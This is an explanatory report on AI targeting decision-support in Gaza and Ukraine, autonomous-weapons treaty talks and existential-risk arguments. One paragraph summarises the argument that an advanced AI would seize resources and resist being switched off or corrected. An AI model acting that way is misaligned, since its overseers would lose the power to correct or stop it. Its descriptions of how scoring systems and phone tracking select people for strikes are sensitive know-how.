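# AI Targeting Support, Autonomous Weapons Rules and Existential-Risk Arguments

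## What AI targeting support is, and who campaigns about it

AI targeting support is software that searches intelligence and surveillance data, such as drone video, satellite images, intercepted calls or phone locations, and proposes people, buildings or vehicles to attack. A person decides whether to strike. Researchers usually class it as a type of AI decision-support system, which is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person who takes the formal decision. An autonomous weapon system, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Diplomats in Geneva have argued about autonomous weapons for more than a decade. They have spent far less time on targeting software, although *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a comparison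 for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cites reports that Israel has used it in Gaza and that both sides have used it in the Russia–Ukraine war.

Critics of this imbalance hold that a machine can choose most of the people an army kills in a campaign without counting as an autonomous weapon, because a person approved each strike. In its strongest form, the claim applies even when everyone follows the rules. Suppose software proposes nine hundred of the thousand people an army attacks, and an officer approves each one. Different software, or the same software on a different setting, would have led to different people dying. Yet a treaty banning all autonomous weapons would not affect this arrangement, because no weapon fired by itself. The critics add that warnings about human extinction from AI also miss the problem, because the software is under control and doing what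 its owners bought it to do. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) makes a milder version of the argument about autonomous weapons, saying that the focus on them has overshadowed other military uses of AI that might matter more.

Computers have helped officers with such decisions for decades. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of a program that works out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and air defence crews have long relied on software to detect objects in the sky. Such programs follow fixed rules, so the same input always produces the same output. Newer systems use machine learning, which extracts statistical patterns from large datasets, and it is often hard to explain how they get from input to output. Blanchard and Bruun sort the functions of decision support into describing (filtering and flagging information), predicting (where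 enemy troops will move, for instance) and recommending, which includes proposing targets. One system may do any or all of these. Nadibaidze and colleagues distrust the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens its user's judgement, when it sometimes appears to weaken it.

### One strike, two systems

Armies plan attacks in a sequence known as the targeting cycle. Doctrines differ in the details, but Blanchard and Bruun condense several published versions into four phases: setting aims, finding targets, attacking them, and assessing the result. A hypothetical strike shows where each kind of system is used.

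Rockets fired from somewhere in a nearby town are hitting an army's supply base, and the commander orders the staff to stop them. The order is part of phase 1, in which commanders set the goals of the whole effort. Blanchard and Bruun think decision support for setting these goals is probably still more of an aspiration than a reality, though wargaming software may influence the goals indirectly.

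In phase 2 the staff identify targets, draw up lists and choose the means of attack. Armies that have a decision-support system use it mostly in this phase. For example, the software searches a month of drone video and phone records and finds a white lorry that stopped at three places shortly before rockets were launched from them. The driver's phone has also been near the phones of known members of the rocket crew. The software puts the lorry near the top of a list. Proposing a particular person, building or vehicle for attack in this way is called target nomination. An analyst reads the entry. Another program suggests a munition and estimates how many civilians live around the yard where the lorry parks. An officer then approves the strike.

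An army with an autonomous weapon does phase 2 differently. Its staff don't know about the white lorry, so they choose a type of target, such as lorries of a certain size with a launch rail on the roof, inside a marked area of the town, between noon and four o'clock. They load that profile into a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target to dive on. The staff still make a real decision about the type of target, the area and the hours, but the weapon selects the individual lorry.

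Phase 3 is the attack. In the decision-support case, tracking software alerts the operators that the lorry has returned to its yard, and a pilot drops a bomb on it. In the autonomous case, the drone circles over the town until, at twenty to three, its camera detects a shape that fits the profile, and it dives. The operator may have a button to call it off, but the drone does not need the operator to do anything. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that the person who launches such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

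In phase 4 the staff assess the damage, and image-analysis software can help them. The autonomous weapon has no part in this phase, or in any phase but the third. Decision support can appear in all four. (The order is tidier on paper than in practice, where phases overlap and loop back.)

Now suppose that the lorry was delivering drinking water and the object on its roof was a ladder. An autonomous weapon that mistakes the lorry for a target attacks it directly. With decision support, the same mistake kills the driver only if the analyst and the officer accept it and act on it, so Blanchard and Bruun describe the risk from autonomous weapons as direct and the risk from decision support as indirect. Decision support is therefore safer only to the extent that a person is likely to catch the error. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this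 less likely. So does speed, since staff have less time to examine each nomination when software produces them faster than they can be checked. At worst, Blanchard and Bruun write, armies end up using decision-support systems as "de facto" autonomous weapons, with an operator who passively approves whatever the system recommends. Such approval is nominal human input, meaning that a person is formally involved but adds no real judgement.

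### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the debate uses the shorthand of "the loop", meaning the chain of steps that leads to an attack. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person acts. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack by itself, but a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon attacks and nobody can intervene.

One machine can move between these categories. In Blanchard and Bruun's example, the American Patriot missile system, the operator in manual mode decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages by itself. The hardware is the same in both modes, and the difference lies in the crew's settings and orders. According to Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, the Pentagon similarly defines a weapon as fully autonomous if it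 is able and authorised to select and engage targets without human intervention. This definition includes weapons with a human "on the loop", meaning a supervisor who can stop the system.

On paper, decision support always keeps a human in the loop, but terms like "in the loop" describe who can start or stop an attack, not who found the target. The officer who approved the strike on the white lorry was in the loop throughout, but first learned of the lorry when the software listed it.

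### What attackers must do under the law

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, governs strikes of both kinds. Three of its rules come up constantly in arguments about targeting:

- **Distinction.** Attackers must tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at the former. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.
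- **Proportionality.** Attackers may not launch a strike if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The rule tolerates some civilian deaths, and it sets no number.
- **Precautions in attack.** Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military one, choose means and timing that keep civilian harm down, and call off a strike if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

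Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, sets out these three rules. The United States and Israel have not ratified it, but the International Committee of the Red Cross considers the rules customary law, which binds every state.

The legal duties fall on people whichever machine is used, but at different moments. A commander who launches a loitering munition must judge distinction and proportionality before launch, for a target nobody has yet seen, and a school bus may have pulled up beside that target by the time the munition strikes. An officer reviewing a target nomination judges a specific lorry in a known yard, which looks far better legally, but it is doubtful how much of that judgement the officer really makes. Blanchard and Bruun ask whether relying on probabilistic advice weakens the case-by-case care that the rule on precautions demands, and they note that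 the debate on autonomous weapons has given this little attention.

### Two communities of advocates

Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of non-governmental organisations that formed in October 2012 and launched publicly in 2013. According to its *About Us* page, it has more than 300 member organisations working in over 75 countries. Human Rights Watch coordinated it until 2021 and still sits on its steering committee, with Amnesty International, the Dutch peace organisation PAX, Privacy International and others. The coalition seeks a treaty, in the tradition of the campaigns that won bans on antipersonnel landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. Several of its founding groups had been central to those campaigns, according to Human Rights Watch (2013).

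That treaty would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots* describes a version that would ban weapons that target people directly, operate without meaningful human control, or have effects nobody can adequately predict. It would limit the kinds of target that other autonomous weapons may attack, and where and for how long armies may use them. A person would also have to be able to step in and switch them off. Campaigners use "meaningful human control" to mean that people must understand, judge and be able to limit each use of force. They call the reduction of people to data points on which machines act "digital dehumanisation". Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025* announced a wider mandate that includes AI targeting and decision-support systems, while keeping the treaty on autonomous weapons as the primary objective.

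The campaigners have pursued it mostly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. In September 2026 the convention's group of governmental experts, the Geneva expert group, agreed on a text that could lead to international rules, though Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that it is not binding. By then 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Ahead of the convention's Review Conference that November, the campaigners asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). States instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord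 by 2028, without committing to binding rules, as quoted in Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

The existential-risk community is a looser group of researchers, funders and advocates, with no membership list or steering committee. Their main concern is that AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The community's ideas took shape in the early 2000s. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument about AI to a wide readership. Donors from the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money to wherever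 it does the most good, paid for much of the research that followed.

The main argument that AI poses an existential risk runs roughly as follows. Companies may build AI systems that outperform people at nearly everything. Nobody yet knows how to make sure such a system has the goals its makers intended. Whatever its goals are, it will probably pursue them better if it holds on to resources and avoids being switched off, which puts it in conflict with anyone who tries to correct it. If it is more capable than those people, they may fail and may not get another chance. Critics dispute each step, and advocates disagree widely about how likely the outcome is.

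In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. People concerned about this risk differ on what to do about it. Their proposals include technical research on controlling advanced AI, compulsory safety tests, limits on the most capable systems, and a halt to the development of those systems.

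Some people work on both extinction risk and autonomous weapons. Max Tegmark is a founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk. When the Review Conference closed, the Associated Press quoted him complaining about the outcome alongside Stop Killer Robots.

Even sympathetic writers disagree about whether targeting software counts as an autonomous weapon. CIVICUS Lens, which comes from a global alliance of civil society groups, lists Lavender and Gospel as examples of autonomous weapons. Israel has reportedly used these systems to nominate people and buildings in Gaza as targets. Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty*, a news report on the campaigners' appeal, presents AI target selection by Israel and the United States as a "related" concern. The classification matters because a treaty applies only to what its definitions cover.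 One question is whether the definitions of autonomous weapons exclude software that nominates targets for a person to approve. Another, which would remain even if diplomats rewrote every definition, is whether either of the two communities' accounts of what is dangerous about AI explains what happens when software picks the targets and people approve them.

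## How Israel's reported systems turn surveillance data into targets

Most of what the public knows about targeting software in use comes from Gaza. On 7 October 2023 militants led by Hamas, which ruled the territory, killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel, and Israel responded with its deadliest war in Gaza. Two investigations by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its sister publication Local Call described software that helped to choose what to bomb. *A mass assassination factory* (November 2023) describes Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which nominates buildings and other sites. *Lavender* (2024) describes a system of the same name that rates people, and another called Where's Daddy, which alerts officers when a marked person comes home.

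The reporters spoke to seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence for the first article and six officers who had served in the war for the second, and withheld their names. A December 2024 Washington Post investigation, which the NZ Herald republished, drew on more than a dozen people, many also unnamed. One of them asked for anonymity because describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel. The public account therefore combines the army's own publications with statements from insiders that readers cannot check.

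### Gospel and the target bank

Gospel uses a store of intelligence that the military calls "the pool". According to the Washington Post, the spy agency Mossad and the army's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, built it after the 2006 war in Lebanon to keep all military intelligence in one place. The targeting software draws on intercepted calls and messages, satellite photographs, drone sensors, underground seismic monitors, and databases of phone numbers, contacts and chat groups.

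Hundreds of algorithms search this material for signs of a target. Engineers trained one to scan thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for a buried rocket. A former officer said such tools did a week's work in half an hour. Hamas members often used *batikh*, Arabic for watermelon, as a code word for a bomb, but other tools could not distinguish those conversations from ones about fruit. An internal audit found that some of the Arabic-language programs missed key slang.

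The output is a recommended target. It may be the coordinates of a suspected tunnel or rocket or, according to +972 Magazine, the private home of a suspected member of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) suggests that software might propose a home when satellite images, phone data and informants' reports about one militant repeatedly lead to the same address, which will often be where his family lives. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) also links Gospel to "power targets", meaning high-rises and public buildings that, according to intelligence sources, the army bombs so that civilians will put pressure on Hamas. The +972 article describes such strikes at length, but when its sources describe what Gospel itself recommends, they talk about homes.

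An intelligence analyst receives the recommendation. If it passes vetting, a senior officer enters it in the "target bank", a standing list of places to strike. People familiar with the process told the Post that before the war, analysts had to confirm each entry with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it. In 2019 the army set up a division to generate targets with AI, and early in the war about 300 soldiers staffed its "target factory" around the clock.

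The army wanted the software for its speed. +972 Magazine's sources said that in the 2014 and 2021 wars the air force struck 100 to 200 targets a day and ran out of targets with military value, after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. Aviv Kochavi, the chief of staff at the time of the 2021 war, told the Israeli news site Ynet that the army had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in 2021 the machine produced 100 a day. He had promoted the software himself, and officers may not have approved every target it produced. A Unit 8200 commander later said that data science had helped to hit 450 targets in the 2021 war, under a third of the roughly 1,500 that Israel attacked. In 2023 the army's target bank ran low again, and two people familiar with the operation told the Post that the army used Gospel to refill it.

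### Lavender's scores

In earlier wars, "human target" meant a senior commander whom the army was prepared to kill at home. An officer first had to gather evidence of the man's rank, find his address and learn when he was there. After 7 October, according to +972 Magazine, the army extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing, tens of thousands of people. Israeli intelligence had not routinely tracked the junior members, and the army used Lavender to find them.

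Lavender uses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to give almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be active in the military wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Yossi Sariel, the commander of Unit 8200, had described a similar "target machine" in a 2021 book under a pen name. His examples of suspicious traits included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. The Post's sources listed nearly the same traits for Lavender, and added being named in Hamas files.

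Officers decide what score makes someone a potential target. Four of +972's sources said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. One of them, a senior officer identified as B., said that 37,000 was a peak and that the number changed all the time.

Intelligence officers received these names and at first treated Lavender as an auxiliary tool. The sources said that about two weeks into the war, staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred of its selections and found it 90 per cent accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without looking at the intelligence behind each name. For alleged junior militants, the one remaining check on identity was that the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, and that it did not take long to tell a male voice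 from a female one. If the name passed, the army could bomb the house as long as expected civilian deaths stayed within a limit.

The Washington Post's account overlaps with this one but describes more variation in how targets were checked. Its sources said that a Lavender prediction originally needed two pieces of human intelligence to back it up, that the army cut this to one at the start of the war, and that some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without any. Another person said that at certain times the only check was that the target was male. But the article also reports that analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet recommendations from Gospel and Lavender. The 20-second figure is one officer's description of his own work on junior targets, not of every strike in the war.

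### From known members to a list of names

Lavender is a classifier, meaning a program that sorts cases into groups after learning from examples. The best public evidence on its method comes from a talk in February 2023 by the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, who described a tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes that the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology, and identifies the method as positive-unlabelled learning. (Elliott pictures analysts writing down the attributes of a Hamas member themselves, but the talk describes a machine that learns them.)

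In positive-unlabelled learning, engineers start with a group they feel sure about, here the people Israel already regards as members. Everyone else is unlabelled. The unlabelled group is mostly civilians but includes some unidentified members, and the engineers have no group of confirmed civilians for comparison. The algorithm looks for traits, called features, that are common among the known members and rare among everyone else. It then scores each unlabelled person by how closely their data resemble the known members' data, and officers set the score above which a person counts as a potential target.

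Suppose, with invented figures, that sharing a chat group with a militant adds 30 points to a man's score, changing phones often adds 20, and moving house often adds 15. A man who fits all three descriptions scores 65. He is not on the list when the threshold is 70, but he is added if an officer lowers it to 60 the next morning, even though he has done nothing in between. Lavender's actual weights are secret, and Sariel's book describes hundreds and thousands of features, so an officer could not do this sum by hand.

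Lowering the threshold either lengthens the list or leaves it unchanged, and it usually raises the proportion of civilians on it. In another invented example, 10,000 people score 90 or more, including 400 civilians. Another 10,000 score in the eighties, including 1,000 civilians, and 15,000 score in the seventies, including 6,000 civilians. Civilians make up 4 per cent of the list at a threshold of 90, 7 per cent at 80, and 21 per cent at 70, when the list has 35,000 names. Among the 15,000 people added by lowering the threshold from 80 to 70, 40 per cent are civilians.

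B., a source quoted by +972 Magazine, said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", under pressure from superiors who shouted for more. He also said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began to flag police officers and civil defence workers.

The choice of training examples can put people with no tie to Hamas on the list at any threshold. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 that the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. Civil defence workers rescue people from collapsed buildings, so they presumably often phone ambulance crews, police posts and town halls. If engineers label them as operatives, that pattern of calls raises a person's score, and an ambulance driver with the same pattern moves up the ranking.

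Positive-unlabelled learning usually assumes that the labelled examples are a fair sample of the whole group. Israel's files on known members can hardly have been a fair sample if B. is right that nobody tracked the junior members before the war. A model trained mostly on militants whom Israel already watched would pick out people who resemble them, so it might miss a junior fighter who barely uses a phone and flag a shopkeeper who talks to commanders.

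War also changes what the features indicate. By late November 2023, the UN had counted 1.7 million displaced people in Gaza, where moving house and switching phones had become ordinary. If those traits still raised people's scores, they did so for a large part of the population.

### What a 10 per cent error rate means

The reported 10 per cent comes from the sample check, in which staff checked how many of the names Lavender had already selected were right. It is therefore an estimate of the share of the list that was wrong, which is about 3,700 people on a list of 37,000.

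The 10 per cent error rate is uncertain. If the sample held 400 names (an illustrative figure for "several hundred"), chance alone would leave the true rate anywhere between about 7 and 13 per cent, or 2,600 to 4,800 people on the full list. The threshold also changed after the check, and a lower threshold brings in more mistakes. It is also unclear what the check measured. +972 Magazine says in one place that it measured affiliation with Hamas and in another that the 10 per cent were not members of its military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a ministry clerk could count as affiliated without belonging to the military wing. The law of armed conflict protects the clerk as a civilian, so the number of people wrongly listed could be well above 3,700.

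The army reportedly found the error rate acceptable. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, accepts that any such system will inevitably make occasional mistakes, but reports no sign of a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

"A 10 per cent error rate" could also mean that the system wrongly flags one civilian in ten, which is a very different claim. If the system screens *C* civilians and *M* members, wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the civilians, and correctly flags a fraction *r* of the members, its list holds *f* × *C* wrong names and *r* × *M* right ones. The table sets *f* at 10 per cent, *r* at 80 per cent and *M* at 30,000, which is roughly Israel's estimate of Hamas's strength, according to +972. The other numbers are invented for illustration.

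| People screened | Civilians among them | Civilians wrongly flagged | Members found | Names on the list | Share of the list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70,000 | 7,000 | 24,000 | 31,000 | 23% |
| 500,000 | 470,000 | 47,000 | 24,000 | 71,000 | 66% |
| 2,300,000 | 2,270,000 | 227,000 | 24,000 | 251,000 | 90% |

The software is equally accurate in every row, and only the number of civilians changes. When all of Gaza is screened, nine in ten of the names on the list are wrong. Lavender reportedly rated almost everyone in Gaza, but its list peaked at 37,000 names, so it cannot have flagged close to one civilian in ten. If one name in ten on that list was wrong, the system made 3,700 mistakes among 2.27 million civilians, or fewer than two per thousand. A developer could then truthfully report that it was right about 998 civilians in every thousand, even with one name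 in ten on the list wrong.

### Where's Daddy and the marked person's home

A strike requires a location as well as a name and a score. According to +972's sources, Israel's surveillance systems could easily link each person in Gaza to a family house, and several programs then detected when a marked person entered it. The one publicly named is Where's Daddy. Officers entered names, and the program tracked phone locations and automatically alerted a targeting officer, who marked the house for bombing. The sources said the army preferred to strike people at home because they were easier to find there, usually at night, when their families were in the house too.

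The first several thousand people put on the list were members of Hamas's elite Nukhba force, its anti-tank crews, and anyone who had crossed into Israel on 7 October. One source said that everyone Lavender had marked was added later. Relatively junior officers could add names, and one recalled adding about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped.

Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm further technical details. It also doubts the reliability of the tool's data, because phone masts give only an approximate position, and neither mast data nor a phone's GPS shows who is carrying the phone. In B.'s experience, the most common mistake occurred when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, who then died in his place. In other cases, the officers did not check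 the target's location in real time, and he had already left when the bomb fell.

The Post also reported that the army located people by obtaining live photographs of them inside their homes and using facial recognition to match the photographs against pictures in the Lavender database. A soldier told the Post that the matches seemed accurate, but some of his colleagues were worried because nobody had confirmed that the people in the photographs were still active members.

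Errors compound across these steps. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that Lavender is right about a person's membership, the same chance that the phone is with its owner, and the same chance that the owner is still at home when the bomb lands. If the three are independent, the strike reaches an actual member about 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Only the first of the three 90 per cent figures resembles a reported one.

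### Counting the targets

The army's published totals count targets struck, not targets that software nominated. They are inconsistent even for the opening days. Elliott cites air force announcements of 3,600 targets in the first hundred hours, while +972 Magazine cites an army spokesman's statement that gives 2,687 in the first five days, half of them power targets.

According to the Washington Post's summary of a press release from 2 November 2023, the army said Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. The army spokesman put the total number of targets struck, with or without Gospel, at 15,000 in the 35 days to 10 November. That is about 430 a day, roughly four times the rate of the 2014 war. In mid-December, OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) put the total above 22,000 and reported the army's claim that AI was selecting many of the targets in real time.

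None of these totals shows how much the software contributed. Some of the sites were in the target bank before the war, and ground troops presumably called in others. The 37,000 is a separate count of people Lavender marked, and nobody has published how many of them Israel attacked. More than a year into the war, the Post was still using the 12,000 from the first month as its figure for Gospel.

### The Israeli military's account

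The Israeli military advertised Gospel in its November 2023 statement, saying the system "enables the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". An unnamed senior official added that the strikes caused minimal harm to non-combatants.

The Israeli army disputes accounts of Lavender. In a statement to the Guardian, which Elliott quotes, it called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives whom soldiers could attack. *Israel defends using AI database Lavender of alleged Hamas targets* (Schrader, 2024) reports a similar reply from the army spokesman Nadav Shoshani, who said that analysts must do independent analysis and that an intelligence officer and a field commander must both approve every target. The army also denied using AI that "identifies terrorist operatives", according to The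 Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. It described its software to +972 as auxiliary tools and rejected the claim that it had a kill list. It told the Post that the tools had made the process more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

The academics Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the army, and Gal Dahan partly support this account. In Elliott's summary, they describe the software's output as a very preliminary step, after which legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers examine each recommendation in a "target room" and sometimes send it back.

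The two accounts are partly compatible. A database can hold a score for each person as well as a phone number. Schrader points out that, because Israel claims the right to attack any member of Hamas, a database of members is in effect a list of potential targets. The denial that AI identifies operatives is harder to accept, because a Unit 8200 commander had publicly described a tool that does so. He also said in that talk that people make the final decisions, which is the army's position. Elliott reconciles the accounts by suggesting that the army describes how its procedures are meant to work and the officers describe what happened to those procedures in the first weeks of the war.

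That is plausible, but it depends on trusting the officers. In a comment under the article, a former military lawyer named Cox objected that Elliott treated anonymous testimony as fact, though such sources may be biased or poorly informed. The Guardian's report adds less confirmation than it seems to. Schrader writes that the Guardian confirmed +972's story, but the remark he quotes from the Guardian about 20 seconds per target matches B.'s remark in +972 word for word.

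The evidence is strongest on what the tools do. The army's website described a tool like Gospel in 2020 and named Gospel in 2023. The Unit 8200 talk and Sariel's book support the reports about the scoring of people, the features used and the threshold, and Human Rights Watch confirmed the home alerts. Human Rights Watch also found documentary evidence of a fourth tool, which uses phone locations to estimate how many civilians remain in an area. In May 2024 it found that the source code of the army's evacuation website contained population figures and a tally of attacks for each of 620 blocks of Gaza, apparently published by mistake.

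The accounts of how officers used Lavender during the war, including the 37,000 names, the 10 per cent error rate and the 20-second reviews, come from anonymous sources, although the Post's separate interviews support the account of weakened checks. The sources also disagree about dates. One of +972's sources said that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two of the war. Others said that the army approved automatic use of the lists about two weeks in, and that tens of thousands of names were added to the tracking software some weeks later. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used any of the tools, and none of these accounts links a particular bombed house to a particular score.

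## Targeting software in Ukraine and in the US military

Ukraine's army also uses software to find targets, but most of it searches drone video of the front line rather than the phone records of a population. The Ukrainian government publishes far more about its systems than Israel does. It also wants allies and companies to invest in them, so most of the figures come from people with a reason to make the systems sound good.

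### Maps, guns and drone video in Ukraine

Delta, a digital map of the battlefield, connects the other systems. The volunteer group Aerorozvidka created it in the years after 2014, when reports from its reconnaissance drones passed through a chain of radio calls and the target had often gone by the time the artillery could fire. The Ministry of Defence took Delta over in 2023, according to *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to link all its sensors and commanders in one network.) In August 2025 the defence minister, Denys Shmyhal, said he had ordered every level of the armed forces to use Delta, Janes reported.

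In 2024 soldiers were adding more than 600,000 enemy objects to Delta's map each month, each with a classification, a picture and a way to contact whoever reported it. In this basic use, Delta displays positions without recommending targets, and officers choose which to attack and with what. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026), a New York Times report from command posts on the eastern front, describes an officer clicking on a Russian howitzer to see when it was first sighted, how often Ukrainian units had attacked it, and which units they were. In another case the software revealed a hidden artillery crew by combining scattered sightings that meant little separately. That is closer to target nomination, since no soldier had reported a crew there.

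Kropyva and GIS Arta deal with targets that somebody has already found. Another volunteer group wrote Kropyva in 2014. A scout types coordinates into the app on a tablet, and it sends them to the nearest artillery battery and does the ballistic calculations. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite a report that 90 to 95 per cent of Ukrainian gunners use it. GIS Arta shares enemy positions from satellite, radio and internet sources in real time. Journalists have compared both with Uber, because they pass a request to whoever is close enough to meet it. People choose the target and fire, with the software helping them to choose a gun. Nadibaidze and colleagues could not establish what techniques such systems use, and some experts call them traditional software, so they may not be AI.

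Avengers nominates targets by scanning video from drones and fixed cameras for tanks, guns, air defences and infantry, and marking what it finds on the operator's screen. The operator decides whether the marked object is worth reporting or attacking. In September 2024 the system was finding 12,000 vehicles and other pieces of equipment a week, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*. In October 2025 Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* reported an average detection time of 2.2 seconds and an accuracy of 70 per cent. The ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* (August 2026) says that the system processes more than 100,000 video streams a month and detects 70 per cent of all enemy targets.

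The two 70 per cent figures may not measure the same thing. A system that detects 70 per cent of targets misses three in ten, whereas one that is 70 per cent accurate may be wrong about three in ten of the objects it marks. The ministry's August figure covers only missed targets, so it doesn't measure how often the software puts people at risk by mistaking them for soldiers.

Palantir, an American data company, supplies Ukraine with software that overlaps with Delta. Its MetaConstellation tool combines commercial satellite images, heat-sensor data and drone footage, and users can ask to see a particular place at a particular time. Commanders use these data to locate Russian forces and then decide on attacks. Nadibaidze and colleagues quote Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, as claiming in February 2023 that its software was "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine". Karp was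 describing his own company's product, and Ukraine's forces have since adopted Delta throughout. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, Palantir's software also runs a government platform on which Ukrainian companies train models to detect and intercept drones.

The best evidence on speed is one officer's estimate. A battalion chief of staff told Méheut and Konovalova that the time between a unit reporting an enemy position and the first artillery rounds had fallen from at least 20 minutes to between three and five. NV's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes* applied the figure to drone strikes, but the officer was describing artillery fire.

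Officials also publish totals. Shmyhal said in August 2025 that the army was using Delta to destroy more than 2,000 targets a day. Kohanets reports in *AI-Powered Battle Network* that in October he put the number of verified hits at over 130,000, about a quarter of them personnel. Over the two months that Euromaidan Press gives for the count, this averages a little over 2,100 a day, consistent with his August figure. The ministry has since announced a rate of more than 6,600 a day. Like Israel's totals, these include targets that soldiers found unaided, and they rise when Ukraine has more drones. Thomas (2026) reports in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said in September 2026 that drones made over 95 per cent of battlefield strikes.

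Ukraine's defence ministry has built SPECTR, a chatbot that connects to Delta and answers questions. In August 2026 officials told Méheut and Konovalova that commanders would soon test it as an aid in planning attacks.

### The last few hundred metres

Most of Ukraine's small attack drones are first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. Russian jammers often cut the connection just as the drone approaches its target. With terminal guidance, which soldiers call last-mile targeting, the pilot selects an object on the screen while the video still works. A small module on the drone then keeps that object in view and steers towards it, even after the connection is lost. Kyiv Independent reports that the object can be anything on the screen, such as a soldier, a bunker or a missile launcher. In the basic version, the pilot alone judges what the object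 is, and the module only follows its shape.

The module takes over for the final 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. If the link has failed, the pilot cannot call off the attack in that time, even if a civilian walks into view.

The strongest claim for terminal guidance is that it raises the hit rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The claim comes from a March 2025 CSIS report based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. An army that needed eight or nine drones per target would need one or two. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* repeats these figures and adds that one company sells its module for $50 to $100, so it pays for itself almost at once. But the figures are interviewees'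 estimates, and some of them sell the equipment.

Institute for the Study of War (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle but veered away at the last minute. It also reports that both armies had trouble with such drones in 2024 and early 2025 and turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect. In 2024 Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the roughly two million produced. Kyiv Independent has since called the technology fairly standard issue. In June 2026 the government said it wanted computer vision on every front-line drone as soon as possible, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

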